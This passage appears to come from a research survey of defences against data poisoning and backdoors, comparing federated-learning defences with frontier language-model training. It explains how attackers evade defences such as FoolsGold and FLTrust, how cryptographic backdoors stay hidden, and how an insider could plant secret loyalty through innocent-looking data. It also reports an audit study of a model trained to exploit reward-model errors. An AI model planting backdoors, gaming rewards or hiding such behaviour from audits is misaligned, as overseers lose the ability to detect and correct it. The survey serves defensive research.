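Suppose two Sybil accounts have a similarity of 0.95, and an honest client's highest remaining score is 0.2. Each Sybil gets a weight of 0.05 and the honest client gets 0.8, which scale to 0.06 and 1. The last adjustment cuts the Sybils' weights to 0. In one test, FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 Sybils on a system with ten honest clients. No rule that needs an honest majority could have stopped that attack.

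FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker because it looks for accounts whose updates resemble each other. Attackers with several accounts can also hide that resemblance by adding random noise to one account's update and subtracting the same noise from another's, which leaves the sum unchanged. This worked when the server compared all the parameters, but failed when it compared only the tenth or less with the most influence on the model's output. Attackers could still succeed by poisoning only in rounds when the similarity between their accounts was very low, but they then needed at least ten accounts for every honest client with relevant data.

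That helps only if accounts cost something. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a real phone costs about $25, but *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that an attacker could simulate many phones on one powerful computer. A server that accepts only verified phones, or only hospitals under contract, makes each extra account expensive. FoolsGold also becomes slow in large systems because it compares every pair of clients, as *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes. A million clients would require about 500 billion comparisons.

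A language-model developer could set similar caps for websites or raters. In the earlier example, an attacker supplied 12 of the 20 comparisons about treatments for a rare disease. If each rater could supply only one comparison per topic, the attacker would have one vote against eight. An attacker with 12 accounts would have 12 votes again. A company that pays its raters can check who they are, but a chatbot with free accounts has less protection. Anyone can also register a new website cheaply.

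### Comparing contributions with trusted data

A server that starts with a few examples it trusts doesn't need an honest majority. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server train on a small clean dataset in every round, which gives it an update of its own, $u_0$. It then gives each client's update $u_i$ a trust score:

$$T_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{u_i\cdot u_0}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_0\|}\right)$$

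An update that points in the same direction as the server's gets a score of 1, and one at a right angle or beyond gets 0. The server rescales every update to the length of its own and averages them by trust:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\|u_0\|}{\|u_i\|}\,u_i$$

Suppose the server's update to two parameters is (1, 0) and an honest client sends (3, 4). The server gives the client a score of 0.6 and shrinks its update to (0.6, 0.8). An attacker that sends (−100, 0) gets a score of 0, but one that sends (3, −4) also gets 0.6, and its update shrinks to (0.6, −0.8). The average of this update and the honest one is (0.6, 0), so the attacker has cancelled the honest client's change to the second parameter. The server couldn't prevent this, because its own data contain no information about that parameter.

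In the main tests, the server had 100 trusted examples and 20% of clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, a standard backdoor with scaled-up updates succeeded 100% of the time with averaging and 96% with the median, but only 2% with FLTrust. The FLTrust model's error rate was 18%, compared with 16% for averaging without attackers. The clients' data was still useful. On handwritten digits, a model trained only on the 100 trusted examples had an error rate of 21%, and adding the clients reduced it to 5%.

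These results are strong, but Cao, Fang and colleagues designed their adaptive attack, which takes the trust scores into account, to lower overall accuracy. They didn't test a backdoor designed to earn trust, as the (3, −4) update does.

The trusted data must also resemble the clients' data. When 40% of the trusted digits came from one class, the error rate under attack was at most 8%. When 80% did, the error rate reached 90%, no better than guessing among ten digits. On CIFAR-10, a trusted set this skewed caused the same failure even without attackers. Cao, Fang and colleagues suggest hiring people to label examples, and say that Google had employees type on Gboard for this purpose. Their theorem covers any number of malicious clients, but its error bound grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to trusted examples, so 100 examples guarantee very little for a model with a million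 parameters.

Frontier laboratories can afford to write much larger sets of trusted examples. Training on these examples can repair known faults, as it did for Ye and colleagues, but it may leave a backdoor in place if the examples don't include its trigger, as with the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents.

A laboratory could also mix comparisons whose answers it already knows into each rater's work and give less weight to raters who get them wrong. An attacker who answered honestly except on questions about the rare disease would pass this check.

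### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data among many models so that each bad example can affect only one of them. A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns each example to a group based only on the example's content. The developer trains one model on each group, and the models vote on every answer.

Suppose 35 of 50 models label a picture "car" and 15 label it "bird". In the worst case, each poisoned example turns one vote for "car" into a vote for "bird", which reduces the lead by two. Ten poisoned examples could produce a 25–25 tie. In general, if the winner has $n_A$ votes and the runner-up $n_B$, the answer can't change as long as the number of added or removed examples is at most

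$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_A-n_B-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The prediction is therefore safe against ten changes if ties go to "car" and nine if they go to "bird". Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes one and adds another.

This guarantee, called a certificate, holds for any poison, including a backdoor with an unknown trigger, as long as the trigger appears only in the training data. If the attacker also adds the trigger to the picture being classified, the certificate applies to the models' votes on the altered picture.

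The drawback is that each model learns from much less data.

| Dataset | Number of models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

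With 1,000 models, each trains on only about 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding models raises the largest possible certificate, which is half the number of models, but if the models become too inaccurate, they no longer agree by a wide enough margin. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection if its conjecture is right and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

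Much less accuracy is lost when the developer trusts the examples and doubts only their labels, because all the models can share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images. With 1,000 models trained this way on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate, and for half the test images it was certified not to change with up to 392 false labels. These certificates assume that a single false label can flip a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses information from inside the models to measure how much mislabelling the vote can withstand.

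Developers could do something similar with human ratings by training many copies of one pretrained model, each on a different share of the ratings. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested this with 20 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, which voted on each successive piece of text. The researchers poisoned 10% of the comparisons using Fu and colleagues' attack, which makes a model mention a chosen subject. Voting cut the attack's success rate from 35.7% to 1.5% when the subject was Trump, and from 24.3% to 1.6% when it was Starbucks.

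No certificate could have guaranteed the result against this much poison, because with 20 votes a guarantee can hold for at most ten changed votes. A likely reason for the improvement is that each copy saw only a twentieth of the poisoned comparisons. An attack that needs 250 documents to poison one model would need 2,750 to poison a majority of 11 out of 20.

In federated learning, one client can hold any number of bad examples, so Cao, Zhang and colleagues assign whole clients to groups, based on the user ID each client received at registration. They divided 1,000 clients into 500 groups, trained a digit classifier in each, and had the classifiers vote on each image. A hundred malicious clients can affect at most 100 groups, so they cannot overturn an answer that leads by more than 200 votes. The vote was correct and certified for 81% of test images. If each group combines its clients'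 updates by averaging, the server needs only the group's sum, so the defence is compatible with secure aggregation. But a sum over two clients does little to hide each client's update, and larger groups would mean fewer votes.

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains one shared model instead of hundreds. In each round, the server clips the shared model itself and adds noise. After training, it makes many noisy copies of the model and takes a majority vote of their predictions. The guarantee assumes that attackers all scale up their updates in the same round and change their training data by a limited amount. Cao, Zhang and colleagues object that malicious clients can change their data as much as they like, so even one could break the guarantee with a different attack.

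Training many models needn't take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained 16 narrower networks on 1.28 million images in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single wide one. But the 16 networks took 78 seconds to classify 50,000 images, while the single network took 14. A frontier developer would face a similar slowdown every time someone used the model. Dividing the pretraining text among 50 models would also leave each with 2% of it, which is hard to accept when the most capable models learn from as much text as possible. Dividing only the ratings seems much more practical, although voting can't correct a mistake that most raters share.

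### Examining the finished model

A developer can also leave the training alone and search the result for backdoors. Several proofs show that this can't always work.

Wang and colleagues considered an inspector who has a network and a function that gives the correct answers, and must decide whether the two ever differ. They showed how to turn 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a network that gives a wrong answer only on inputs that solve the puzzle, so finding the backdoor is as hard as solving the puzzle. A puzzle with 100 yes-or-no choices has about $10^{30}$ combinations, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every such puzzle.

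Another of their proofs concerns searches that follow the slope of a network's output towards suspicious behaviour. Suppose a backdoor activates only when the average of $n$ input values, each between 0 and 1, exceeds three quarters. The chance that a random input does so is at most $e^{-n/8}$, which is about $10^{-43}$ for an image with 784 pixels. Everywhere else the output is flat, so there is no slope to follow. (The sketch in the paper sets the threshold at one half, which random inputs exceed half the time, but the argument works with a higher threshold.)

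They also linked backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that cause a network to make mistakes. Under mild conditions, a network that is vulnerable to adversarial examples can also be given a backdoor through a small change to its parameters. So nobody can guarantee that a network cannot be backdoored without first solving the problem of adversarial examples.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to hide a backdoor using cryptography. The model misbehaves only on inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the attacker's secret key. An inspector who can only query the model can't feasibly find even one input on which it behaves differently from a clean model. For some simple kinds of network, the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who can read every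 parameter.

These results rule out a test that catches every possible backdoor, but they don't show that the backdoors attackers actually plant are hard to find. The attacker in Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' paper trains the model and can build it around the secret key. Someone who posts web pages or submits ratings has to rely on the developer's ordinary training, which can leave traces like those Biswas and colleagues' tests found in backdoored adapters.

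In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find a hidden goal in a language model. They taught a model about supposed errors in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors that it had been taught about but not trained to exploit. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to its parameters and training data, and they found the hidden goal by searching the data, studying the model's internal activity and provoking unusual behaviour. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the goal.

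A federated developer has the parameters but not the data, a combination that none of the four teams had. Frontier laboratories have both, so this evidence is more encouraging for them. But the experiment was small, with one model and four teams, and the goal affected many ordinary answers rather than appearing only after a rare trigger.

In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent investigated 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The agent did best with tools that only prompt the model. Hidden behaviours were easier to find when the researchers had taught them through invented documents than through demonstrations. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues partly used invented documents, so the success of the 2025 teams may overstate how well audits work on other models.

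*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built specifically for backdoors. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts a model to reproduce text from its training, then tests fragments of that text for the unusual internal patterns that triggers cause. It recovered working triggers from a range of models without being given the trigger or the behaviour in advance. The scanner should suit backdoors taught through repeated examples, but hidden preferences like those Draganov and colleagues planted may have no trigger to recover.

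Forethought suggests an experiment in which a developer could plant several passwords of its own and train the model to ignore them, in the hope that the model would also learn to ignore an attacker's password. This defence is untested.

### Keeping records for later audits

The teams in the 2025 audit could search the training data only because someone had kept it. A developer can make such a record tamper-evident by computing a short fingerprint of each batch of data and including the previous batch's fingerprint in the calculation. Changing an old batch then changes every fingerprint after it. If outsiders hold copies of the fingerprints, an insider can't change the record undetected.

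Forethought describes three levels of protection. At the strongest level, a company keeps a record of all training data, audits the finished model, and prevents anyone from replacing the model once it is deployed. The middle level leaves out the record. At the weakest level, the company only audits, so an attacker could replace the audited model with an unexamined one. The author suspects that frontier companies are at the weakest level and expects that even the middle level will eventually be insufficient.

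Forethought proposes contests between attackers and defenders to find out how much records help. The defenders start with the best current filters and audits, and the attackers get increasing access until they succeed. The defenders then improve their methods or receive extra information, such as where each example came from. Before spending money on collecting complete records, a company could use these contests to learn whether it needs them.

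A record can't show whether an example is harmful. In one attack that Forethought considers, an insider copies a half-trained model and trains the copy to be secretly loyal to someone. The insider then searches for innocent-looking text that would push the original model's parameters in the same direction. The record would include this text, but nobody reading it would have a reason to be suspicious. Forethought therefore recommends extra checks on data created partway through training.

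A federated server that uses secure aggregation could at least record who took part in each round, and that record might help the developer identify accounts that were often present before a backdoor appeared.

### Which defences carry over to frontier models?

The table matches each federated defence with its nearest counterpart in frontier training. "Tested" means researchers have tried the counterpart on language models, though usually ones much smaller than frontier models.

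| Federated defence | Assumption | Nearest counterpart | Does the assumption hold there? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Accounts are costly to fake | Caps on text per website or ratings per person | For paid raters, mostly; for websites and free accounts, no | Analogy |
| Median, Krum and similar rules | Most contributors are honest and broadly agree | Robust combination of raters' preferences | Often not, especially on rare topics | Proofs for simple reward models; otherwise analogy |
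| FoolsGold | Attackers resemble one another more than honest clients do | Searches for coordinated accounts or near-copies of text | Only against attackers who don't vary their contributions | Analogy |
| FLTrust and training on clean data | Trusted examples cover the behaviour under attack | Safety training on the developer's own examples | For known harms, yes; for unknown triggers, no | Tested, with mixed results |
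| Voting among groups of clients | Few sources are malicious, and each group has enough data | Models trained on separate shares of the ratings | Plausible for ratings; costly for pretraining | Tested with 1 billion parameters |
| Differential privacy | Few attackers work together | Private training on users' data | Not for web text, where one person can post many documents | Analogy |
| Proofs of update length and checks on client software | The attacker must manipulate an update | Control of the laboratory's own machines | Yes, but poisoned data gets past it | Analogy |
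| Tests of the shared model | The backdoor leaves traces that a test can find | Audits and backdoor scanners | Sometimes | Tested on deliberately altered models |
| Lists of participants and saved copies of the model | Investigators can later identify the bad source | Tamper-evident records of training data | Yes, if the records are complete and someone can recognise the poison | Data searches tested in one audit; tamper-evident records only proposed |
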